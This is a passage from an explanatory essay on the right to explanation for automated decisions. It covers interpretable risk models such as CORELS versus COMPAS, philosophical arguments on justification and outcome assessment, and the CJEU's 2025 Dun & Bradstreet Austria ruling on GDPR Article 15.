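If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to test them all, so Rudin's group used theorems to exclude most of them. The search of the Florida data then took less than a minute.

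A man of 19 with no criminal record can see from the published rules that the model predicts his arrest solely because of his age and sex, and that it would have predicted no arrest if he had been 21 or a woman. He therefore needs no separate explanation of the outcome. Publishing the model would also help judges. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see the omission in a published model, whereas an explanation of one score usually covers only the factors used to calculate it.

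Short models also reduce the risk of clerical errors. Rudin supposes that people filling in the COMPAS survey make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. With the three entries that CORELS needs, the chance is about 3 per cent.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent when her team ran them on the same fixed data. The team gained more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. Their most accurate final models were short and had meaningful inputs. In her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed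 a complete black box.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark for this argument because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably follow it if its owner published it. CORELS matched its accuracy, which showed that courts gained no accuracy from the secrecy, but not that three rules can equal the best complex model available. For that, Rudin relies on other studies of rearrest, in which standard and interpretable methods did about equally well, and on her experience with data whose columns have an obvious meaning. She concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, although she thinks developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. Her evidence dates from 2018 or earlier, before companies offered language models like today's, so it can't show whether a readable model could replace one of them for judging application essays.

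Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree with Rudin that explanations of black-box models are of little use to lawmakers. But they think that choosing an interpretable model sometimes means accepting a less accurate one, as in medicine, and that lawmakers should openly acknowledge this. A patient might reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one from an interpretable model. A defendant has less reason to make that choice, particularly when, as in Florida, the secret score is no more accurate.

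Rudin proposed two possible laws that don't require anyone to settle the general question. Under the stricter one, nobody could use a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under the weaker one, an organisation that introduced a black-box model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were. A regulator would then have a figure for that particular bank or hospital and could ask whether the extra accuracy justified the loss of interpretability. The reported accuracy would depend heavily on how hard the organisation had tried to build the interpretable model. Building a good one takes skill and time, and a company that sells secret scores has little reason to invest in it.

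### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Employees who install their own web browser stay in the job longer than those who use the one that came with the computer, according to a study that Selbst and Barocas discuss. A hiring rule based on this would be simple, but applicants still wouldn't know why their choice of browser should matter or whether it was fair to judge them by it. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive. They think lawmakers and computer scientists have concentrated on inscrutability and neglected this problem.

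People who read a model's rules usually judge them by intuition, which sometimes works well. Researchers who trained a model to predict the risks of pneumonia found that it linked asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knew a little about the two illnesses could see that this looked wrong. The link was real, but it existed because asthma patients noticed breathing trouble early and hospitals treated them faster. If the model had linked survival with skin cancer instead, even a doctor might not have known whether the link made sense.

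People can also find an intuitive reason for almost anything. In a well-known case, a model distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal was in the snow, and that each remembered a version that seemed to make sense.

They therefore want developers to document their aims and constraints, how these affected the choice of data, inputs and prediction target for the model, and what staff do with the output. One lender may predict which applicants will default, for example, and another how much profit each will bring. A bank may automatically refuse everyone whose risk of default is above 50 per cent, while a credit union sends everyone between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use an ordinary default model to find people in poorly served areas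 who will accept excessive interest, and nobody could discover this by reading the model.

The developers would also record the options they rejected and why. Selbst and Barocas suggest publishing these records in an impact statement, as American agencies do for projects that affect the environment, or keeping them on file for a regulator or court. They imagine a lender that scores people by their social media data. Journalists discover that it refuses black applicants more often, and some of those applicants sue. When their lawyer asks an engineer why social media should matter for credit, the engineer can only answer that the two are correlated in the data. If the court accepts only intuitive reasons, the lender loses. But the documents might show that the team had tested the model without the social media data and found a wider racial gap.

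Such documents would help the court only if they were honest and complete, and the company writes them. Lawyers can question the engineers under oath, but most decisions never reach a courtroom. Developers also can't record a problem they haven't noticed. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma link by inspecting the model, and a perfect record of their intentions would not have included it. Selbst and Barocas accept this and want documentation in addition to a readable account of the model. They expect that a few models will remain puzzling even with both.

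### What the powerful owe the public

So far the people with a claim to an explanation have mostly been applicants, defendants and others with a decision of their own to understand or dispute. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that some explanations are owed to the whole political community. His argument has four steps:

1. Organisations increasingly use computer systems to govern, which means to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works.
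2. Power of some people over others conflicts, unless it meets certain conditions, with individual liberty, with equality between citizens and with a society's ability to govern itself.
3. One condition is publicity. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.
4. They can determine this only if the powerful explain their decision-making to them.

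COMPAS illustrates why he looks beyond the individual case. In the past, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures and courts. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could influence them by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness. A defendant given a perfectly accurate explanation of his own score would learn nothing about that instruction. Similarly, a social media platform's decision to show one person's post to fewer people may hardly matter to her, but millions of such decisions can change what a country talks about.

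According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar's argument requires those who govern in this way to disclose their decision rules and to show that their training data are appropriate evidence, that the decision process is robust, and that it reaches the right decisions for the right reasons.

The argument is most convincing for public agencies and large platforms, which are Lazar's examples of computational government. It might also apply to a university that awards public money. A shop that screens applications for a weekend job exercises some power, but it is less clear that it governs anyone. The argument gives individuals no special claim to hear about their own cases. Lazar presents it as a complement to Vredenburgh's argument.

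### Whether laypeople could use it

None of these authors would be satisfied with source code alone. Selbst and Barocas point out that most people can't read it and that even programmers may be unable to tell from it how a system decides. The authors differ in what they want disclosed and to whom.

| Author | What to disclose | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | General rules, the reasons for them, and what tends to bring about the results they reward | The people subject to the decisions, with expert help |
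| Rudin | The whole model, wherever a readable one performs as well | Anyone |
| Selbst and Barocas | The developers' aims, choices and rejected options, and how staff use the output | The public, or a regulator or court |
| Lazar | The rules, and grounds for trusting the data, the process and the reasons | The political community |

Grote and Paulo object in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025) that laypeople can't make real use of explanations of algorithms. Huang and Grote report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) that Grote and Paulo think interpreting such explanations correctly takes both statistical training and knowledge of the field. How much this matters depends on the system. Most defendants could follow the three rules from Florida, and Australians could check the welfare calculation. But few people could judge whether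 a personality test predicts good work, even if they had all the studies.

Vredenburgh replies that people don't have to do this alone. When Indiana automated its welfare system, applicants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. She wants people to have free access to experts and advocates, a role that caseworkers and union representatives have sometimes filled. An adviser who understands an institution can use that knowledge for many clients and may notice patterns that no single client could see, such as several qualified people failing the same test. Vredenburgh argues from examples, not from a trial of such a service, so it is uncertain how many people it would help and who would pay for it.

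Experts can also go wrong when they can't see how a system works. Journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS by fitting a simple model to its scores. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin thinks this didn't follow, because COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Differences in results between groups would still matter, but the journalists would have had to see the system's rules to know what it used.

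Grote and Paulo prefer what Huang and Grote call a medical model, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe, much as patients take medicines without reading the trials. Huang and Grote object that this takes away people's agency, and the Behm case suggests a practical problem too. Weber and Dwoskin report that companies selling personality tests had studied the effects on applicants of different races and genders and found no harm, but that there was little research on disability. An inspector who checked only for harm by race and gender could have approved the test that Behm failed.

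## The case for justifying the decision instead

The university in the bursary example can tell the refused student exactly how her school affected her score. A completion rate of 0.4 earned her 8 points, 4 fewer than the average applicant got. She may accept every figure and still think the university should not have counted the rate at all.

To defend the rule, the university could show that the rate helps predict who finishes a degree, even among applicants with equal grades. It would also need a reason for giving bursaries to the students most likely to finish when others may need the money more, and an answer to her complaint that other pupils' records count against her. The formula doesn't contain these reasons. They would form a justification, meaning grounds for thinking that a decision, or the use of a system, is legitimate. Several philosophers and lawyers think a justification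 matters more than an account of what the computer did, though they disagree about whether the student herself needs to receive it.

Sometimes a system calculates what its developers intended, but they chose the wrong thing to calculate. Huang and Grote explain that developers often can't measure what they care about and have to use recorded data instead. Developers have used health costs to represent health needs, although people who can't get treatment cost little however ill they are. They have also used criminal history to represent the risk of reoffending, which penalises people from heavily policed communities, and a school's past results to represent a student's ability. A developer could explain any of these calculations perfectly without noticing the mistake.

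### What people want from an explanation

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor determines what an explanation must contain by asking why people want one. She finds four main motives. People want institutions to be open about how they decide, they want to check decisions for fairness, and they want enough control over their own affairs to get a different result. They also want to know whether a system harms society, as YouTube's recommendations may do if they lead viewers towards conspiracy theories. One explanation needn't serve all four purposes, but Taylor thinks people should generally be able to get explanations that serve each of them.

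She then makes two assumptions about explanation that most philosophers would accept. The first is that you can at least partly explain an event by naming something that made a difference to it, which is the idea behind counterfactual explanations. The second is that a good explanation has to suit the person asking. After a car theft, an engineer may want to know how the window broke, while the thief's friend wants to know why he stole the car.

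Suppose a lender turns down a mortgage applicant and tells her that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. That is enough if she only wants to apply again, but to judge whether the lender treated her fairly, she also has to know why loan history counts. The lender may use it as evidence that people handle credit responsibly, or merely because it tends to go with wealth, which is harder to defend. Loan history made the difference either way, so to tell which reason applied she needs what Taylor calls a reason explanation, an account of an action that gives the agent's own motives for it.

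Taylor sees three obstacles to providing all this:

- In a complex model, it may be impossible to identify reliably what made the difference. An explanation that exists only in principle is no use to the people who want one.
- A computer system has no motives, so it may make no sense to ask for its reasons. Taylor compares this to asking a cloud why it rained on her.
- A lender that answered every such question would have to reveal far more than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries. Defenders of a right to explanation must show that the benefits justify this burden.

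She therefore recommends judging automated systems by their results. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, people have enough reason to object to it without finding out how it reached its decisions. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

Taylor proposes outcome assessment. An auditor following this proposal might compare refusal rates between schools or income groups without ever opening the student's file. Outcome explanation, by contrast, would tell the student why the university refused her.

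### Whose reasons they are

The first obstacle is probably the least serious, because a counterfactual search can find a difference-maker for almost any model that somebody can run. Huang and Grote cite Baron (2023), who shows that counterfactuals capture difference-makers under certain conditions.

The lack of motives is harder to overcome. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the two main families of theories of reasons. According to the first, reasons depend on an agent's mental states or dispositions, and it is unclear how anything inside a black-box model could amount to treating a fact as a good reason. According to the second, giving reasons means showing a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view, which the tools that explain models don't do.

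But even if the formula itself has no reasons, the university had reasons for designing it as it did. Its statisticians gave the completion rate a weight of 20 because it predicted who would finish, and somebody decided that the formula should predict this. Taylor answers that organisations often keep such reasons secret too, but she accepts that if a company became more open, people could reasonably ask for its reasons. Her argument therefore doesn't rule out the records of aims and rejected options that Selbst and Barocas want developers to keep. It gives lawmakers a reason to question the organisation rather than examine the software.

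Outcome assessment also fails to serve one of Taylor's original motives. A report on a lender's refusal rates won't help a mortgage applicant decide what to change before applying again. Taylor admits it is unclear how well assessing results would protect people's autonomy or meet the other goals, and she leaves the details to a later proposal.

### What an auditor can find

For discrimination, the case for looking at results is much stronger. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle with the EEOC, the American agency to which Kyle Behm and his father had complained. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the agency could compare results across many applicants, and that this revealed that the company's software routinely rejected people over 55.

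Edwards and Veale reached a related conclusion in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, warning of a "transparency fallacy". They argued that most people have too little time, money and expertise to make use of an explanation. A right to explanation could then become as ineffective as consent to privacy notices, which people click through without reading. The controller would have formally complied, but individuals would still have to find out what was wrong with the system.

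They put more hope in measures that make controllers examine a system before it harms anyone, including audits, certification and the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Before launching the bursary scheme, the university would have had to ask whether it needed the completion rate and whom the rate might disadvantage. A good assessment would benefit the student even if she never heard of it.

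This also moves the burden of proof. Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself, whereas developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable. They usually do this by testing it on past cases that weren't used to train it. If there are enough of these cases and they resemble the ones the model will be used on, its error rate in the test is a good estimate of its future error rate. Nobody has to understand how the model works to make this estimate. The estimate can fail if the population changes or if the model has relied on a coincidental pattern in the data, so somebody has to keep checking the error rate after launch.

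Audits and impact assessments can become mere paperwork, just as explanations can. Stewart lists Edwards and Veale themselves among the scholars who warn that formal mechanisms may become rituals. A controller writes its own impact assessment, and the GDPR doesn't require the controller to publish it. The Behm case suggests that auditors find only what they look for.

### Whether there is a right at all

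Karlan and Kugelberg go further in *No right to an explanation*. They argue that for most cases and most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. They examine three popular versions:

- a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision
- a right based on public reason, the idea that those in power must justify what they do on grounds citizens can share
- a right to a higher-level explanation of an entire automated system

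They conclude that each version is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get the benefit people hope for. This counts against both outcome explanations and mechanism explanations, and against arguments like Lazar's about what the powerful owe the public.

The student with the mistyped grade average might not need an explanation. A right to see and correct her data would protect her at least as well as a counterfactual or the formula.

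Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because people who get no explanation often can't tell that anything went wrong. Even rare cases may justify a right. Few people are imprisoned unlawfully, but all prisoners have a right to challenge their detention in court. The comparison works better for parole or welfare than for a weekend job in a shop, where a mistake does much less harm.

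### What we ask of human decision-makers

Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar policies in social and natural science. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whom Huang and Grote cite on this point, asked whether people hold computers to a double standard. A loan officer can say that an applicant's debts were too high, but nobody can inspect his brain to check that this was his real reason, and he may not know himself. Zerilli and colleagues worried that people overestimate how transparent humans are and therefore ask too much of automated systems.

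Taylor cites the philosopher Alex London, who observes that doctors recommend many treatments they cannot explain well, because there is strong evidence that the treatments work. London thinks it is misguided to demand an explanation of every automated recommendation in a field like medicine.

Vredenburgh can avoid the charge of a double standard because the right she defends isn't based on complaints specific to algorithms. In *The Right to Explanation* she accepts that bureaucracies are also opaque, and her argument from informed self-advocacy applies to them too. But this means many more institutions would have to explain themselves, which makes Taylor's worry about the burden more pressing.

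Others question whether humans and computers are equally opaque. A loan officer who tells one applicant that debts matter most has some reason to treat the next applicant the same way, and his manager can hold him to what he said. An explanation that software generates after the event doesn't constrain the model's later decisions in this way. Stewart adds that lawyers can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm. He also points out that an algorithm makes identical decisions in thousands of cases and can produce exact scores, such as 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, which people could test by changing an input. It may be reasonable to ask more of a system that can be tested this way.

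The double-standard argument is convincing against a demand for every detail of a model's inner workings. But it doesn't excuse controllers from giving reasons, because people expect reasons from a loan officer too. If he said he had followed his instincts, the applicant would have grounds for complaint, even though it is normal for people to decide that way.

### Reasons like those in a court judgment

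*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) traces the appeal of a right to explanation to the long-standing duty of courts to give reasons. It argues that there is a persistent gap between what the right requires and what machine-learning systems can deliver.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, wants to close that gap with a different kind of document. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). Intuition or bias may lead a judge to a verdict, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and law. Nobody expects it to describe which of the judge's neurons fired. Górski thinks the technical tools that explain models often give borrowers a description of that kind.

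Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score with a judge who consults an expert. Polish judges seldom depart from expert opinions, but they can't justify a judgment merely by noting that an expert gave one. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by pointing to the score. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning. Opaque risk-scoring tools contributed to discrimination against families, and officials relied on the results because the "computer said so".

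A proper justification, on his account, sets out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and connects them in an argument that both the customer and a supervisory body can follow. He also draws on European guidelines that list what a controller should tell people about profiling. Applied to the bursary, which he doesn't discuss, they would require answers to questions like these:

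| What the guidelines ask for | What the university would have to tell the student |
|---|---|
| The categories of data | It used her grades, her attendance and her school's completion rate |
| Why they are pertinent | Why another pupil's failure to finish should bear on her application |
| How the profile is built, with any statistics | How the statisticians chose the weights from past bursary holders |
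| Why the profile is relevant | Why a likely graduate should have priority for the money |
| How it is used in the decision | A score below 60 led to a refusal |

A published formula would answer most of the last question and part of the first. The student would want to argue about the entries that begin with "why".

Górski wants courts to read the right to explanation broadly enough to include a justification, in particular under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive. Despite his title, he doesn't want to abolish the right. He calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction" because a company can comply with the rules without telling borrowers anything they can use. He relies partly on earlier studies, including his own, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that an explanation tool had highlighted in texts. These studies support his complaint about technical explanations,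 but he didn't test whether borrowers do any better with a legal justification.

He suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason Giving Without Reasoners*, warns that the reasons may be plausible rationales that officials approve without scrutiny. A bank's model might refuse a man a loan because of his postcode while a language model writes him a well-argued letter about his debts. Separating discovery from justification makes this easier, since the reasons in the letter need not be the ones that produced the result. A judge can rationalise as well, but other judges can overturn the judgment, and lawyers will quote it in later cases. To check that a bank's letters are honest, somebody would have to compare them with what its model computed, which again requires an explanation of the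 result.

### When the system is better overall

Taylor's proposal faces a different difficulty. Suppose the university knew which of 1,000 applicants would finish a degree, and compared its predictions made with and without the school's completion rate.

| Applicants | Wrong predictions without the rate | Wrong predictions with the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from schools with low rates | 50 (25%) | 60 (30%) |
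| 800 from other schools | 200 (25%) | 140 (17.5%) |
| All 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 200 (20%) |

An auditor who looked only at the total would recommend keeping the rate, since it prevents 50 mistakes. An auditor who compared the groups would see that students from low-rate schools now bear more of the mistakes. Neither could tell the refused student whether she is among the 60. If she is, it doesn't help her to know that the university now judges other people more accurately.

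In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vredenburgh made the general point that a person can object to a violation of her rights even if the system does better overall. Supporters of outcome assessment could reply that every procedure makes some mistakes, and that a less accurate one would wrong more people. That is a good reason to choose the more accurate procedure, but it doesn't show that the university may ignore someone who thinks it has made a mistake about her.

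Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe the people they judge duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers know and how they act on it. Automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. For instance, a university that can't tell how an opaque model assessed an applicant's record may be unable to say that it gave her case proper consideration. The duties apply while the university is deciding, so it could breach them even if she never asked for an explanation. Grant and colleagues see such breaches as a weighty reason against using opaque systems, which leaves open whether a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh them.

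Scholars also disagree about what a justification should cover. For Huang and Grote, it concerns whether an institution may use a model at all, for everyone the model affects. They cite Dishaw (2025) for the opposing view, that a justification has to convey the reasons for the particular decision. The student could accept that the university has good grounds for its formula and still ask for its grounds for refusing her. To answer, the university would have to mention her recorded grade average of 6.0. If a clerk had mistyped that average, even an excellent defence of the formula would not justify the refusal.

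## What the law requires

In the EU, how much a university must tell a student about a refused bursary depends on the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two groups of scholars interpreted that phrase in opposite ways in 2017, the year before the GDPR began to apply. In 2025, in a case about a ten-euro-a-month phone contract, the EU's highest court chose between the two interpretations.

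### The dispute of 2017

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguished two things that a controller might explain. One is the functionality of the system, such as the kinds of data a credit-scoring program considers. The other is a specific decision, such as how the program weighed one woman's data to reach her score. They concluded that the GDPR gives people a "right to be informed" about how the system functions, and no right to an explanation of a specific decision. (Wachter and Mittelstadt also helped to write the proposal for counterfactual explanations.)

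Wachter and colleagues based part of their argument on how the GDPR was drafted. In 2013 the European Parliament wanted to put a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" into the binding article on automated decisions. The member states preferred to mention it in a recital, and the final text followed them. Wachter and colleagues inferred that lawmakers had deliberately left the right out of the article. A recital can't make up for the omission, because the EU's court has held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but can't itself be one.

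Article 15 lets people ask about the logic of an automated decision at any time, including after a refusal. But the sentence granting this right also covers the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, and the German version speaks of intended consequences. Both expressions refer to the future, so they would be odd ways to describe a decision the controller has already made. Wachter and colleagues thought the words about logic had to fit with the rest of the sentence, and noted that most national laws under the 1995 directive had required information only about the system in general. They conceded that the wording alone couldn't settle the question, and that courts might one day require explanations as a safeguard under Article 22.

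Selbst and Powles answered them in the same journal later that year, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that information about the logic of a decision is an explanation if it is meaningful to the person who receives it, whether or not lawmakers use the word. They proposed judging whether it is meaningful by what she can do with it. At a minimum, it should enable her to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, for instance by contesting the decision or working out whether she has a discrimination claim. They didn't want the law to prescribe a method of explanation. For example, a rule that every explanation must list the main factors might rule out a useful neural network that its owner could explain another way.

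Selbst and Powles also disputed the division between explaining systems and explaining decisions. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input and has no special rules for individual cases. Someone with a complete explanation of the model and her own data therefore has an explanation of her result. Selbst and Powles asked what meaningful information about the system a controller could give her without also explaining her result. The controller could list the inputs without their weights, but they thought such a list was hardly an explanation.

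The bursary formula supports their argument, because anyone with the formula and the student's three inputs can calculate her 54 points. The argument is weaker for a black-box model, whose owner can offer people only a rough summary. For such models, the division that Wachter and colleagues drew still makes a real difference to what people receive. But the test of what a person can do with the information would cover that case, because a summary that didn't help her contest the refusal would fail it.

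Selbst and Powles also objected to the title of Wachter and colleagues' paper. The title denied that any right to explanation existed, although the paper accepted a limited right to an explanation of how systems function. Selbst and Powles expected the first company sued under these articles to quote the title in its defence.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

For several years, many people couldn't get any explanation at all. The duty to describe the logic depends on an automated decision covered by Article 22, and credit agencies argued that they only calculated scores while the banks made the decisions. The banks didn't know how the agencies had calculated the scores, so a refused borrower could get no explanation from either.

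The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether the agency's clients, such as banks, grant credit. In that case, the agency, which holds the model, must provide the explanation.

The judgment didn't settle how detailed the explanation must be. Priit Pikamäe, the advocate general in the case (a member of the court who proposes an answer before the judges decide), thought a controller should explain both the method of calculating the score and the reasons for a certain result. He also thought it should disclose in general terms which factors counted and how much. The court had an opportunity to rule on this in a second case, which it had put on hold while it dealt with SCHUFA.

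### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a contract for ten euros a month with a woman called CK in the court papers. It refused because an automated credit assessment by the firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she couldn't afford the payments.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it did not have to disclose anything more. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this inadequate. The ruling became final, but the firm provided nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided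 that CK had received enough information. She then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

The Vienna judges noticed something worse than a lack of detail. The score that the firm had shown CK indicated that her credit standing was very good, whereas the phone company had treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month. Either the firm had used a different profile for the phone company or its account of the calculation was wrong. The judges asked an expert what CK would need in order to understand the assessment. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), he listed at least the following:

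- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted the firm to let CK check what she was told by giving her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Advocate General Richard de la Tour's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024) describes a demand for at least 25 comparable cases with the names left in. If other people with similar data had received much better scores, CK would have had evidence that the firm's account was false. But the list would also have shown her strangers' credit records.

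In the bursary example, the expert's list would correspond to the student's three inputs, the formula, her 30, 16 and 8 points, and some other applicants' scores for comparison. The list combines a nearly complete mechanism explanation with an outcome explanation. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled CK to everything on the list.

### What the Court decided

In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the CJEU started with the wording of Article 15 of the GDPR. Some language versions call for useful information, others for relevant or significant information, and the English "meaningful" can suggest both that people can understand the information and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the right, which for automated decisions is mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the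 decision. They can't do this effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

The Court's central conclusion, in paragraph 57, is that Article 15, read with Recital 71, provides a "genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism involved" and "of the result of that decision". The recital isn't binding, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15, which is. Wachter and colleagues had thought the article's wording didn't allow this.

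Later paragraphs describe what the explanation has to contain:

- Paragraph 58 entitles the person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile.
- Paragraph 59 rules out two ways of complying. The controller can't merely send her a complex formula, such as an algorithm, and it can't describe every step of the process in detail either, because neither would be concise and intelligible.
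- Paragraph 61 requires a description from which she can understand which of her data the controller used. The complexity of the system is no excuse for leaving this out.
- Paragraph 62 suggests that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The last of these is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't use that term. It didn't require controllers to give one, and it left the Vienna court to decide what would be enough for CK.

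The judges also dealt with the contradictory scores. If Dun & Bradstreet had never shown CK the profile it made for the phone company, she could demand it as part of her own data. Under paragraph 65, the firm also had to explain the difference between the bad result and the good one it had told her about. It therefore had to describe how it had actually reached the bad result, and a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough.

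The court gave CK fewer means of checking such an account than its advocate general, Richard de la Tour, had proposed. He wanted people to receive enough information to verify that it was accurate and that there was an objectively verifiable causal link between the method and the result. He also wanted controllers to describe how they weighted their criteria. The judgment doesn't repeat either requirement. The court observed that people can check their personal data by using the ordinary right to a copy, which would have revealed the clerk's mistake in the bursary example. But a copy of her data wouldn't show CK whether the firm had weighted the criteria equally.

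Under paragraphs 74 to 76 of the CJEU's judgment, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out, because a state can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

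This procedure lets an independent authority compare the explanation with the real calculation. It helps the affected person less, as the Vienna judges had pointed out, because she may have to contest a decision using information that only the authority has seen. Richard de la Tour expected conflicts with trade secrets to be uncommon because, on his reading, controllers don't have to disclose their algorithms to people who couldn't understand them.

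### How each side can claim the judgment

People who favour mechanism explanations can point to the words "functioning of the mechanism" and "procedure and principles". NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the case, suggests that from a technical standpoint these words arguably cover how a firm turns raw data into values for each factor and how a mathematical model turns those values into a score. On that reading, the firm would still have to disclose much of what is on the expert's list, but in plain language.

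Supporters of outcome explanations can answer that the Court cared only about the procedure as applied to one person's data to produce one result. The Court rejected the formula and the full list of steps, which are the two things a strict mechanism explanation might consist of. It suggested instead a statement of what would have changed her result, which a firm can produce without showing her its model.

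Neither side gets everything it wants. If the university sent the refused student only the counterfactual about her grades, paragraph 62 seems to approve of that kind of statement. But the statement would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 61, because she couldn't tell from it that the university had also used her attendance and her school's record. If the university sent her only the formula, she might object that she didn't know which values it had used for her. However, the formula is a single line of arithmetic, so it is doubtful whether it counts as "complex". A letter that gave the formula with her values filled in would probably satisfy every paragraph.

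The judgment gives less to those who want a justification. The Court mentioned the "reasons which led to that decision", but it meant the reasons people need to know to contest the decision. The judgment does not oblige a credit agency to show that date of birth or address is a fair ground for refusing someone a phone. Once CK knew that the firm had used them, she could argue that they were not fair grounds.

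In the 2017 dispute, Selbst and Powles were right that the right exists, and the Court's reasoning closely resembles theirs. Like them, the Court tied the meaning of "meaningful" to the rights that the information serves, and it did not accept that an access request yields only a general description of the system. The judgment leaves uncertain how much a person must be told about the mechanism along with her result.

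### What courts and regulators have done since

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services within two weeks of the judgment, telling credit agencies to expect a high standard. A general description of the scoring procedure would probably not be enough, and the information had to concern the individual's own case. Agencies could tell people how a change in their data would have altered the result. Agencies that relied on trade secrets would have to show them to the authority. The authority could fine agencies that failed to provide the information.

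In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde ruled on an energy supplier's use of credit scores. The supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, had obtained the scores from the credit agency KSV1870. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part. It held that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision and had failed to give the customer meaningful and understandable information about its logic. The campaign group noyb (2025), which brought the complaint, reports that both companies had to explain their decisions to the customer in a comprehensible way.

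German courts have mostly asked for explanations of the individual score. The Regional Court in Bayreuth, in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), required an account of which inputs had affected a score, in what way and with what weight. The case behind the SCHUFA judgment also returned to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The claimant had a score of 85.96 per cent, and a lender had rejected her loan application. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, Hesse's data protection regulator had declined to act because it considered SCHUFA's answers sufficient. The court disagreed on 19 November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA must explain individually which factors produced the 85.96 per cent and how it weighted them. That goes further than paragraph 62,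 since a counterfactual needn't reveal weights.

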